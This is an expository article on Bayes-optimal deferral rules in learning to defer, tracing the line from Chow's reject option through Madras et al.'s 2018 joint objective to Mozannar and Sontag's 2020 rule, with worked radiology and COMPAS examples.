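# Bayes-optimal deferral rules in learning to defer, and when they stop deferring

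## Background: classifiers that may decline to answer, 1957 to 2016

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing cases between a program and a human expert. Training produces a classifier, which labels cases, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers each one. Chest X-rays are a common example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point to neural networks that can outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Since many obstacles still limit full automation, they suggest triage as an intermediate step, in which the program reads some scans and passes the rest to a radiologist. Online platforms already moderate content in roughly this way, with an algorithm filtering the easy cases and human moderators screening the others.

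Which cases should the program pass to the radiologist so that the two together make as few errors as possible? Once the program is as accurate as the radiologist, does the best rule still have it pass any cases on?

Both questions grew out of an older, simpler problem in which a classifier may decline to answer and incur a fixed penalty, and nobody models what happens to the case afterwards.

### Labels, posteriors and errors

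A classifier h takes an input X, here the scan, and predicts a label Y, such as "healthy", "pneumonia" or "other disease". The scan rarely determines the label, because patients with identical scans can have different conditions. The class posterior η_y(x) = P(Y = y | X = x) is the true share of patients with label y among all those whose scan is x. For example, a scan might have posteriors of 0.7 for healthy, 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.1 for other disease.

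The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Most of the theory uses it, although it treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which hospitals would not. The conditional error err_model(x) is the probability of a wrong label given the input, so it equals one minus the posterior of the label the classifier picks. On this scan, the label "pneumonia" has a conditional error of 0.8 and the label "healthy" has a conditional error of 0.3.

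The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the label with the largest posterior at every input, and no other function of X has a lower expected loss. It still errs on three in ten scans of this kind. More training data would not lower that error rate, because the scan doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Using a sharper scanner or adding the patient's history might lower it, since either would change X.

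### Chow's rule

The option of declining entered the theory through work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn print and electrical noise as a statistical decision problem. Chow assigned weights to the various kinds of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credits him with the general solution and describes a simpler case in which a correct answer has zero loss, every wrong answer has the same fixed loss, and declining has a smaller fixed loss. Later work mostly sets the loss for a wrong answer to 1 and writes c for the loss for declining.

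The best rule under these prices comes from a comparison at each input separately. Expected loss over all cases is an average of the expected losses at the individual inputs, and a choice made at one input does not constrain the choice at another. If the program answers at x, the best it can do is name the likeliest label, at an expected loss of 1 − max_y η_y(x). If it declines, it pays c whatever the truth is. Declining is therefore cheaper exactly when

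1 − max_y η_y(x) > c, that is, when max_y η_y(x) < 1 − c.

Mozannar and Sontag paraphrase Chow's rule as "predict only if one is 1-c confident". When confidence is exactly 1-c, predicting and declining have the same expected loss.

If declining has a loss of c = 0.1, the threshold in Chow's rule is 0.9. When the largest posterior is 0.95, the program answers, because the expected loss from answering is only 0.05. When the largest posterior is 0.7, that expected loss is 0.3, so the program declines. If the two kinds of input are equally common, a program that follows Chow's rule has an expected loss of 0.075, compared with 0.175 for one that always answers.

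The penalty c for declining must be above 0, because at c = 0 the program can reject everything without loss. With two labels, c must also be below 0.5, because the larger posterior is never below 0.5 and a guess is therefore at least as good as declining once c reaches 0.5. With K labels, the largest posterior can fall as low as 1/K, so declining can be better than guessing for any c below 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 for ten labels. Most authors still keep c below 0.5. Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the intuition that under this limit a program with less than an even chance of being right should always decline.

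The rule stops declining when max_y η_y(x) ≥ 1 − c at every input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. The program answers on ties. With c = 0.1 and inputs whose largest posteriors are 0.95 and 0.92, it answers everything. High average accuracy is not enough. If nine inputs in ten have a largest posterior of 0.98 and the tenth has one of 0.6, the average is 0.942, which is above the threshold of 0.9, but the rule still declines on a tenth of all cases. Lowering c to 0.04 raises the threshold to 0.96, so the program would then decline both inputs in the first example.

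All of this assumes that the program has the true posteriors, but a real program has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An overconfident program may stop declining altogether. If it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.95 when the true posterior is 0.7, it will answer at an expected loss of 0.3, although declining would have meant a loss of only 0.1.

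### Two functions in place of one threshold

For decades, the usual method was to train a classifier, treat its score as a confidence, and decline to answer when the score fell below a threshold. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed in *Learning with Rejection* to learn a classifier h and a rejector r together, each from its own family of functions. Here, r(x) = 0 means that the classifier answers and r(x) = 1 means that it declines. The loss on a case x is 1 if r(x) = 0 and h(x) is wrong, c if r(x) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

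Cortes and colleagues accept that the second function is redundant in the ideal case, where training may choose any function at all. Chow's rule needs only the largest posterior, and a classifier that reports true posteriors already supplies it. But real training searches a limited family, such as straight-line cuts, and they argue that the score of the best classifier in that family need not indicate where the labels are noisy.

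"Learning with Rejection" (2016) illustrates the problem with inputs on a line; the numbers here are invented. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The label is a coin flip below 2, always negative from 2 to 6, and always positive above 6. The best single cut is at 6, which errs only on half of the inputs below 2, for an expected loss of 0.1. The confidence-based rule treats distance from the cut as certainty, so it declines the inputs nearest to 6 first. Those labels are fully predictable, and the random ones lie at a distance of 4 or more. If each declined input incurs a loss of c = 0.1, no band of declined inputs around a cut at 6 brings the expected loss below 0.1. Moving the cut to 3 and declining everything within 3 of it lowers the loss to 0.06, the best any cut with a band around it can do. Keeping the cut at 6 and adding a separate rejector that declines inputs below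 2 lowers it to 0.02.

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives a similar example in two dimensions. Points are distributed uniformly on a disc. One straight line bounds a region where both labels are equally likely, and a second line separates the two labels in the rest of the disc. A linear classifier and a linear rejector reproduce the Bayes-optimal solution for any penalty for declining below one half. An alternative design gives "decline" its own linear score alongside those of the labels and chooses the highest. It cannot reproduce the solution because the region where "decline" scores highest is a wedge, while the noisy region has a single straight edge.

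Another argument for training the two together is that it lets the classifier specialise. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), who study systems that route inputs among several models, observe in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* that separate training fits each classifier to the whole range of inputs, even if the router will later send it only a small part of them. In favour of training in sequence, Hendrickx and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that the designer can use any standard learning algorithm for the classifier.

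Cortes and colleagues compared their method with an established confidence-based algorithm on seven public datasets. With the loss for declining set at c = 0.25, their method reduced the average loss from 0.158 to 0.043 on a dataset of skin samples and from 0.061 to 0.030 on one of banknotes. The older algorithm declined only near the boundary between the labels. When they forced it to decline as often as the new method on the skin data, it misclassified 13.5% of the cases it kept, compared with 3.0% for the new method. The gains were statistically significant on five of the seven datasets. On a sixth, of liver patients, the new method declined 98% of cases and had an average loss of 0.248, about the same as if it had declined them all.

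### Surrogate losses and consistency

Training cannot directly minimise the loss of the pair, which is the number of errors plus a penalty for each refusal. A small change in a classifier's parameters usually changes no label, so the loss is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and its slope cannot show how to improve the parameters. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that typically lies above the loss it replaces. For labels y coded as +1 and −1 and a classifier with score f(x), one surrogate is exp(−y·f(x)). It is about 0.14 when the score is 2 on the correct side, 1 when the score is zero, and 7.4 when the score is 2 on the wrong side.

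A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to good decisions. Consistency is the minimum guarantee. It means that minimising the surrogate over all functions, with unlimited data, gives the Bayes-optimal decisions. Some of the papers call this property calibration.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training neural networks, illustrates the guarantee. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the program assigned to the true label. Suppose one of two labels has a posterior of 0.7 and the program assigns it probability q. The expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), and setting its derivative to zero gives q = 0.7. Minimising the expected loss therefore recovers the true posterior, and Chow's threshold can be applied to it for any penalty on declining to answer.

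This guarantee is in some tension with the case for two functions, because consistency concerns a search over all functions, where a threshold on the posterior would be enough, while the line example concerns a search over a few. Still, a surrogate that leads to the wrong decisions even with every function available is hard to trust with fewer, so researchers treat consistency as a minimum requirement.

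For two labels, Cortes and colleagues prove that one of their surrogate losses for the classifier-rejector pair is calibrated, meaning that its minimiser agrees with the Bayes-optimal pair both on which label to give and on when to decline. They also show that any pair's excess loss over the best possible is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times its excess surrogate loss, where c is the fixed penalty for declining. At c = 0.1 that factor is about 1.4. *Boosting with Abstention*, a companion paper by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri from the same year, also proves calibration for the surrogates behind a boosting algorithm, again for two labels and a fixed penalty.

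### More than two classes

In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the construction to K labels. They gave each label and the rejector a separate score, and the program declines when the rejector's score is zero or less. One part of their surrogate loss penalises answering when rival labels outscore the true one, and another penalises declining. The constants α and β set how steeply these parts rise.

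The classifier comes out right: it picks the label with the largest posterior. The rejector is where the trouble lies. With exponential functions in both parts, it can match Chow's rule only if the ratio β/α equals both of the following numbers:

(K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c) and 2√((1 − c)/c).

For two labels the expressions are equal, and at c = 0.1 both are 6. For ten labels and the same c, they are 26 and 6, so no single ratio can equal both.

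Chow's rule depends only on the largest posterior. If that is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 may fall on a single rival label or be spread evenly over nine, and the rule treats both inputs as exactly borderline. The surrogate also depends on how the remainder is spread, so the first input is borderline at a ratio of 6 and the second at a ratio of 26. With a ratio below 26, the program declines some inputs it should answer, and with a ratio above 6, it answers some it should decline. A ratio between 6 and 26 causes both errors. This problem cannot arise with two labels, because the whole remainder falls on the other label.

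Ni and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight classes, using a closely related loss. They tuned one version to meet the condition against wrongly declining and another to meet the condition against wrongly answering. At c = 0.4, the first declined nothing and the second declined 28.8% of cases, while a plain cross-entropy classifier with Chow's threshold declined 17.3%. At c = 0.2, however, the second version declined somewhat less than cross-entropy (23.2% against 28.3%), although it was expected to decline too often. On a small real dataset of yeast proteins with ten classes, the classifier-rejector methods declined every test case even at c = 0.4. Cross-entropy did as well as or better than the other methods on all five real datasets. It is also convenient because c does not appear in its loss, so changing c requires a new threshold but no retraining.

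This failure holds for the particular extensions that Ni and colleagues analysed in 2019. They said it remained open whether some other loss for a classifier and a separate rejector could be consistent, although Mozannar and Sontag later described the result as showing that consistency is impossible for such surrogates with many classes. In 2023, Mao and colleagues showed that consistent losses do exist, so the obstacle was the choice of loss rather than the use of two functions. They first ruled out surrogates that violate a certain technical condition, then built families that satisfy it and are consistent.

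### What a fixed price leaves out

Whoever receives a declined case can also get it wrong, and is more likely to do so on some cases than on others. A constant c does not capture this variation, even when it is correct on average. Suppose a radiologist errs on 2% of common scans, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 42% of the other fifth, which are of a rare and difficult kind. The average error rate is 10%, so c = 0.1 seems reasonable. Under Chow's rule, the program declines a difficult scan on which its own chance of error is 0.3, and the chance of error rises to 0.42. It keeps a common scan on which its chance of error is 0.08, although the radiologist's is only 0.02.

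Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, make the same criticism of the whole line of work since Chow, that a constant cost ignores the quality of the expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) writes the learning-to-defer objective with separate terms for the expert's loss and the cost of consulting the expert. Removing the expert's loss gives the older problem of rejection. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the expert-loss term in 2018.

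## Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's joint objective, 2018

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with the loss of whoever receives the case, and called the result learning to defer. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. In their example, a program that detects melanoma is unreliable on non-pigmented cases, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

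### The two-stage system

Each case has an input x, a true label y that is 0 or 1, and side information z that only the expert can see. The program goes first and outputs either a label, which becomes the system's answer, or PASS, in which case the expert decides using both x and z. The expert may be a person or another program, such as proprietary software. The designer cannot change the expert and knows it only through its past decisions.

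*Predict Responsibly* opens with a judge who receives a risk score in a bail case. Its two-stage system doesn't cover that arrangement, because the judge combines the score with their own opinion, while in the system either the model or the human answers each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits the 2018 paper with introducing learning to defer as a mutually exclusive choice of this kind.

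The setup also treats the expert as a fixed function of x and z, so the expert's answer to one case doesn't depend on which other cases arrive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found evidence against this. They asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images that a later deferral method had deferred. People who received a heavily unbalanced mix of the two classes were less accurate on the more common class than people who received a more even mix, whichever class was more common. Deferral methods do produce such mixes. On a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data, three methods set to defer a tenth of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

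### The likelihood and its logarithm

Write p_model(x) for the probability that the classifier assigns to label 1, and p_expert(x, z) for the probability that the expert assigns to it. As before, r = 1 means that the expert answers. Madras and colleagues start from the probability that the system as a whole assigns to the true labels of a dataset:

P = ∏_i [p_model(x_i)^(y_i) · (1 − p_model(x_i))^(1 − y_i)]^(1 − r_i) × [p_expert(x_i, z_i)^(y_i) · (1 − p_expert(x_i, z_i))^(1 − y_i)]^(r_i)

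Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the exponents determine which probabilities affect the product. The exponent y_i inside each bracket selects the probability of the true label, and r_i outside the bracket selects whose probability is used. Each case therefore contributes only the probability that whoever answered it gave to the true label.

Training looks for the classifier and rejector that make P as large as possible, or equivalently make its negative logarithm as small as possible:

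L = −Σ_i [(1 − r_i) · ℓ(y_i, p_model(x_i)) + r_i · ℓ(y_i, p_expert(x_i, z_i))],

where ℓ(y, p) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Suppose the classifier answers one case and gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and the expert answers another and gives the true label 0.6. Then P, the product of these probabilities, is 0.54, and L, the negative natural log of P, is 0.62. The classifier's case contributes 0.11 to L and the expert's contributes 0.51.

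As defined, ℓ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and higher values are better. The minus sign in front of the sum turns it into a loss. Later in the paper, the training objective has no minus sign, so ℓ there has to be read as a loss. Below, L_model and L_expert stand for the losses −ℓ(y, p_model) and −ℓ(y, p_expert).

For a single case, the best r selects the smaller of L_model and L_expert. The rejector can't compare them directly because it has neither the true label nor the side information. It can only learn from past cases which loss tends to be smaller at inputs like x. Madras and colleagues therefore describe r as a gating variable rather than an expression of uncertainty. They borrow the idea from mixtures of experts, an older design in which a gate distributes inputs among several predictors and training adjusts all of them, though here the designer does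 not control one of the predictors.

### Fixed-price rejection as a special case

The paper's one theorem states that learning to defer reduces to the older problem of rejection when the expert's loss is constant. Add a fee g for each deferral, so that the objective becomes

Σ_i [(1 − r_i) · L_model,i + r_i · L_expert,i + r_i · g].

If the expert's loss is the same number a on every case, the last two terms combine:

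Σ_i [(1 − r_i) · L_model,i + r_i · (a + g)].

This is the objective for rejection with a fixed penalty c = a + g. For any c, setting g = c − a makes the two objectives equal for every classifier and rejector, so the same pair minimises both.

In the paper's reviews, published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the proof uses an objective with a penalty term that the original objective lacks. Without that term, the equivalence holds only when the rejection penalty c equals a. For an expert who is always right and fully certain, that penalty would be 0, which rejection with a fixed penalty has to rule out.

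If the loss counts errors, only an expert who is always right or always wrong has the same loss on every case. For the expected loss, however, it is enough that the average of L_expert is the same at every x, because the rejector depends on x alone. An expert who errs on 10% of cases at every input is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.1 for rejecting. Learning to defer differs from rejection with a fixed penalty only if the expert is better on some kinds of input than on others.

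### Training the pair

The value of r is either 0 or 1, which leaves training with no slope to follow. Madras and colleagues have the rejector output a deferral probability π(x) instead, and treat r as the result of a coin flip with that probability. The expected loss on a case is then

(1 − π) · L_model + π · L_expert.

The joint objective's slope with respect to π, the probability of deferring, is L_expert − L_model. Training lowers π where the classifier had the smaller loss and raises it where the expert did. The classifier's loss has weight 1 − π, so cases that will probably go to the expert have little influence on the classifier. In principle, this lets it specialise in the cases that are not deferred.

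Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, note that this formula splits the likelihood of a random mixture into separate terms for the classifier and the expert. A system that defers at random with probability π gives the true label a probability of (1 − π) times the classifier's probability plus π times the expert's, and its loss would be the negative logarithm of that sum. The 2018 loss instead averages the two negative logarithms, using the same weights. If π is 0.5 and the true label has probability 0.9 from the classifier and 0.1 from the expert, the mixture's loss is 0.69 and the 2018 loss is 1.20. The two losses are equal when π is 0 or 1.

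Madras and colleagues flip the coin once per case during training. An actual coin flip would block the slope again, so they use the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the flip with a smooth function of π and a random number u between 0 and 1:

r̃ = σ((log(π/(1 − π)) + log(u/(1 − u))) / τ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When the constant τ is small, r̃ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the probability that it is close to 1 is about π. r̃ still varies smoothly with π, so the model can be trained by gradient descent. Mozannar and Sontag report that the published code uses π in the loss instead of r̃. Because the loss is linear in r, this gives the exact average loss over the random draws of r.

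The rejector takes the classifier's prediction as an input, so training could distort the prediction to make the rejector's task easier. Madras and colleagues suggest preventing this with a stopped gradient, which treats the prediction as a fixed number when training adjusts the rejector. They want the classifier to remain a good predictor in its own right. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier then trains on its own cross-entropy loss alongside the rejector and no longer adapts to the expert. If so, only the rejector learns the expert's strengths, and the classifier loses the specialisation that a joint objective is meant to produce.

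Once training is over, there are no more coin flips, and the system defers whenever π(x) is above 0.5.

A simpler version starts from a trained classifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1 and adds two thresholds. The system answers 0 when the score is at or below the lower threshold, answers 1 when it is at or above the upper one, and defers in between. Madras and colleagues chose the thresholds by random search, trying 1,000 combinations and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The search takes the expert's loss into account, but the resulting rule depends only on the score, so it treats two patients with the same score alike even if the expert is reliable on only one of them.

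Their other aim was fairness between two groups, such as younger and older patients. They add a penalty to the loss for unequal error rates in the whole system's output. The penalty is a weight α_fair times the average of the gap between the groups' false positive rates and the gap between their false negative rates. If the false positive rates are 30% and 20%, and the false negative rates are 25% and 35%, both gaps are ten percentage points and the penalty is 0.10 times α_fair. In the two-threshold version, each group can have its own pair of thresholds.

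### Experiments with simulated experts

Madras and colleagues used two real datasets, each with a yes-or-no target. Decisions by real experts were hard to obtain, so they trained a second neural network to simulate the expert's decisions. This network received one piece of information that the classifier did not.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Target | whether a defendant reoffends | whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of accompanying illness, is above 0 |
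| Expert's extra information | whether the defendant reoffended violently | the patient's primary condition group |
| Groups for the fairness term | Black and non-Black | over and under 70 |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Error of the simulated expert | 24% | 16% |
| Error of the baseline classifier | 29% | 21% |

The extra information in COMPAS is part of the answer, because anyone who reoffended violently also reoffended. No judge could know it at a bail hearing, but it creates a clean test in which the expert is certain to have the correct answer for one set of defendants and has no advantage on the rest.

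The first of three scenarios uses these experts unmodified. They are more accurate than the classifier but were trained without regard to fairness. Learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection with a fixed penalty. Most of the improvement was in fairness, since the expert already provided the accuracy.

In the second scenario, the simulated expert is strongly biased because Madras and colleagues trained it with a fairness weight of −0.1, which rewards unequal error rates. They trained over 1,000 systems with different settings on COMPAS. Many more of the deferring systems had low deferral rates with the biased expert than with the ordinary one, and they deferred at different rates for the two racial groups. The rejecting systems behaved the same with both experts because their training never uses the expert's decisions.

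The third scenario bears most directly on when deferral should end, because the expert is less accurate overall than the classifier. The expert still has extra information, but Madras and colleagues flipped its predictions with a probability of 30% for one group: defendants below the mean age in COMPAS, and male patients in Heritage Health. Such an expert can still be useful, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose that younger and older defendants are equally common, and that before the flips the expert errs on 24% of each group and the classifier on 29%. The flips raise the expert's error on the younger group to 0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 76% = 39.6%, and its overall error to 31.8%, which is worse than the classifier's 29%. Yet a system that defers on every older defendant and classifies every younger one itself errs on only 26.5%.

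In the experiment, the best deferring systems were more accurate than the expert alone, the baseline classifier alone, and the rejecting systems at every deferral rate. They deferred more cases from the group where the expert was reliable and fewer from the other. Their accuracy rose over roughly the first 40% of cases deferred, while for the rejecting systems the first 10% of cases passed to the expert helped little more than the last 10%. The gains were modest, with all the accuracies plotted for COMPAS between about 67% and 74%. Still, replacing this expert because of a worse overall error rate would have made the system less accurate, because the classifier was better on average but not on every kind of case.

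Madras and colleagues also checked whether the extra accuracy came with worse results for the worst-served people. They divided each dataset into four subgroups and found that the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup. One NIPS reviewer cautioned that if two systems do equally well on their worst subgroup, the one with higher overall accuracy must do better on its other subgroups, so its errors may be less evenly spread.

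The same reviewer objected that the comparison with rejection was not quite fair. Training a deferring system requires the expert's decisions as well as the true labels, whereas training a rejecting system requires only the labels. Experts also differ, so a system trained on one may not suit another. Madras and colleagues answer in the paper that the decisions could come from many people, since research finds common trends in how people decide. The reviewer raised the score because of this answer, but the three scenarios do not test it, because each uses the same simulated expert in training and testing. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues included COMPAS cases with real human predictions in their 2023 benchmark.

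### Where log loss and error disagree

The 2018 objective compares the two parties by log loss, and a hospital or court would usually care about errors. The two measures can rank the classifier and the expert differently. Take an input where the likelier label has a posterior of 0.7 and the classifier reports exactly that. It errs on 30% of such cases, and its expected log loss is

−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61.

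Suppose the expert is right on 80% of these cases but always claims to be 99% sure. The expert's expected log loss is

−0.8 log 0.99 − 0.2 log 0.01 = 0.93.

Nearly all of the 0.93 comes from the fifth of cases where the expert is wrong and gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01. Minimising log loss therefore keeps all the cases in this example with the classifier, although deferring them to the expert would cut the error rate from 30% to 20%. If the expert gave the same answers but claimed 80% certainty, the expected log loss would be 0.50 and the cases would go to the expert. The classifier keeps the cases once the expert's claimed certainty exceeds about 94%.

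Overconfidence in the classifier has the opposite effect. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to its prediction at an input where it is right 70% of the time, its expected log loss is 1.39. An expert who is right only 60% of the time, and assigns 60%, has an expected log loss of 0.67. The objective then favours deferring to the expert, even though the expert errs more often.

Human experts often give only a label, without a probability, and log loss can't score a label alone. The simulated experts avoided this problem because they were neural networks that output probabilities. When Mozannar and Sontag later tested the method, they had to assign losses to bare labels. They also proved that a loss of this type is inconsistent, and in one of their experiments the method learned never to defer. If the same objective counts errors instead of using log loss, it doesn't need the expert's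 probabilities. At the first input above, the classifier's expected loss is then 0.3 and the expert's is 0.2, however sure the expert claims to be, so the case goes to the expert.

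## The optimal deferral rule, derived in 2020

Mozannar and Sontag wrote the objective in a form that works with any costs, including a plain count of errors. If the classifier answers, the system pays l(x, y, h(x)), which depends on the input, the true label and the classifier's answer. If the expert answers m, the system pays l_exp(x, y, m). The system loss is the average of whichever cost applies:

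L(h, r) = E[ l(X, Y, h(X)) · 1{r(X) = 0} + l_exp(X, Y, M) · 1{r(X) = 1} ],

where 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Log losses for both parties give the 2018 objective. If both costs count errors, the result is the 0-1 system loss:

L_0-1(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ].

This is the share of cases in which the system's final answer is wrong. The formula does not include the side information Z, although Z affects the expert's answer.

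### The rule and its proof

Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper gives the pair that minimises the 0-1 system loss over all functions:

h*(x) = the label y with the largest η_y(x),

r*(x) = 1 exactly when P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max_y η_y(x).

The system defers when the expert's accuracy at x is at least the largest class posterior. The original proof takes a few lines, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) spells out the steps.

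Start by fixing an input x. Neither h nor r sees anything except x, so h(x) and r(x) are now constants, while Y and M still vary between cases that share this input. The average loss over those cases is

(1 − r(x)) · err_model(x) + r(x) · err_expert(x),

where err_model(x) = 1 − η_h(x)(x), one minus the posterior of the label that h picks, and err_expert(x) = 1 − P(M = Y | X = x). The system loss is the average of this expression over all inputs. As with Chow's rule, it is enough to minimise the expression at each x separately.

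The predicted label affects only err_model(x), so the label with the largest posterior is best if the classifier answers and doesn't affect the loss if the expert answers. With that label, err_model(x) = 1 − max_y η_y(x).

Since r(x) is either 0 or 1, the expression equals one of the two errors, and the best r(x) selects the smaller. Deferring is at least as good as predicting when 1 − P(M = Y | X = x) ≤ 1 − max_y η_y(x), which rearranges to the rule above. No other pair of functions has a lower error at any input, so the lowest possible loss is E[min(err_model(X), err_expert(X))], where err_model(X) is the model's error when it predicts the most probable label.

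Take the scan with posteriors of 0.7 for healthy, 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.1 for other disease. Suppose that, among patients with this scan, the radiologist recognises 90% of the healthy ones, 80% of those with pneumonia and 50% of the rest. The radiologist's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. This is above 0.7, so the system defers, and the chance of error falls from 0.30 to 0.16. The radiologist can beat the best possible reader of the scan by using information the scan lacks, such as the patient's history. An informative Z makes the expert's answer and the true label dependent given x. The proof allows for this because, as Mou and colleagues point out, it does not assume that the two are independent given x.

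*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes the result as a generalisation of Chow's rule that replaces the fixed threshold of 1 − c with the expert's accuracy at x. In the earlier example of a radiologist who is better than the program on common scans but worse on difficult ones, Chow's rule has an overall error of 14.8%, which is worse than the program alone (12.4%) or the radiologist alone (10%). The 2020 rule sends the common scans to the radiologist and leaves the difficult ones to the program, for an overall error of 7.6%.

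The same argument applies with general costs, except that the system compares expected costs. Suppose a patient's scan indicates a 0.2 chance of pneumonia and the patient is otherwise healthy, a missed pneumonia costs 10, and a false alarm costs 1. The classifier's best answer is "pneumonia", with an expected cost of 0.8. A radiologist who misses 10% of pneumonias and raises a false alarm on 30% of healthy patients has an expected cost of 0.44, so the system defers to the radiologist. If it compared error rates instead, it would keep the case, because the classifier can answer "healthy" and be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 26% for the radiologist.

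### When the classifier is already fixed

The largest posterior belongs in the rule only if the classifier picks the likeliest label. A hospital that buys a finished program has to take its mistakes as given. The first step of the proof still holds, but err_model(x) is now whatever the program's error happens to be. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the rule for two fixed classifiers, one of which can hand cases to the other. The comparison is between each one's actual probability of being right. With a human in the second role and no charge for deferring, the system defers when

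P(M = Y | X = x) > η_h(x)(x).

Suppose the program labels the scan above "pneumonia", which has a 20% chance of being right, and the expert has a 50% chance. A rejector that compared the expert's chance with the largest posterior, 70%, would keep the case, and the program's label would have an 80% chance of being wrong. Deferring would reduce the chance of error to 50%.

The same work also shows what a wrong deferral decision costs. Wherever a rejector departs from the optimal rule, it loses the difference between the two error probabilities, so its excess loss is

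E[ |err_model(X) − err_expert(X)| · 1{r(X) ≠ r*(X)} ].

If scans like the one above make up a tenth of all cases, keeping them adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the system loss. Wrong deferral decisions add almost nothing to it on inputs where the classifier and the expert are about equally accurate.

### Several experts, or one who tires

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state the rule for J experts. Let α_j(x) = P(M_j = Y | X = x) be the accuracy of expert j at x. The classifier answers if

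max_y η_y(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x),

and otherwise the case goes to the expert with the highest α_j(x). The proof is the same, with J + 1 errors to compare at each input. If three radiologists are right on a scan with probabilities 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84, and the largest posterior is 0.7, the third one reads it. Adding an expert can never raise the lowest achievable loss, and adding an exact copy of an existing expert leaves it unchanged.

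The rule picks one answer and never combines several. If there are two possible labels and three experts are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time. But when the largest posterior is 0.75, the rule keeps the case with the classifier, because no single expert is more likely to be right. To use the vote, the designer would have to add it as another expert.

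An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their version of the rule replaces the expert's accuracy at x with the expert's accuracy at x and time t, so the same scan may go to the radiologist at 8 a.m. but stay with the program at noon. Tracking the time helps only if the radiologist is more accurate than the program at some times of day and less accurate at others. Otherwise, the radiologist should receive the same cases all day.

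### Ties

When the expert and the classifier are equally likely to be right, both actions have the same expected loss, and papers break the tie differently. Mozannar and Sontag's formula defers, although they describe it as rejecting the classifier only if its expected error is higher than the expert's. Mou and colleagues also defer, and say that this is a convention. Montreuil and colleagues use the classifier. Nalisnick, in *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)*, defers on ties with one expert, and with several experts uses the classifier only if it is strictly better than all of them.

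How ties are broken never changes the error rate, but it can greatly change the deferral rate. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist are both always right on the clearest 60% of scans, and the classifier is better on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag's convention sends ties to the radiologist, who then reads 60% of all scans. Montreuil and colleagues' convention leaves ties to the classifier, so the radiologist reads none. Whether deferral stops when the classifier matches the expert therefore depends on the convention for ties. Even a tiny penalty for consulting the expert would break ties in the classifier's favour.

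### Training the parts separately

In the proof, the best label at x does not depend on the rejector. With unrestricted functions and enough data, a designer can therefore train the classifier without considering the expert, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare it with the classifier's.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had already built such a system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. A neural network learned to grade the photographs. Two smaller networks then learned to predict how likely the doctors and the grading network, respectively, were to err on each photograph. The system ranked photographs by the difference between these predictions and gave the grading network those on which it had the greatest predicted advantage. Training used disagreement among doctors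 as a proxy for their error, so a photograph that most doctors misread in the same way would have looked easy.

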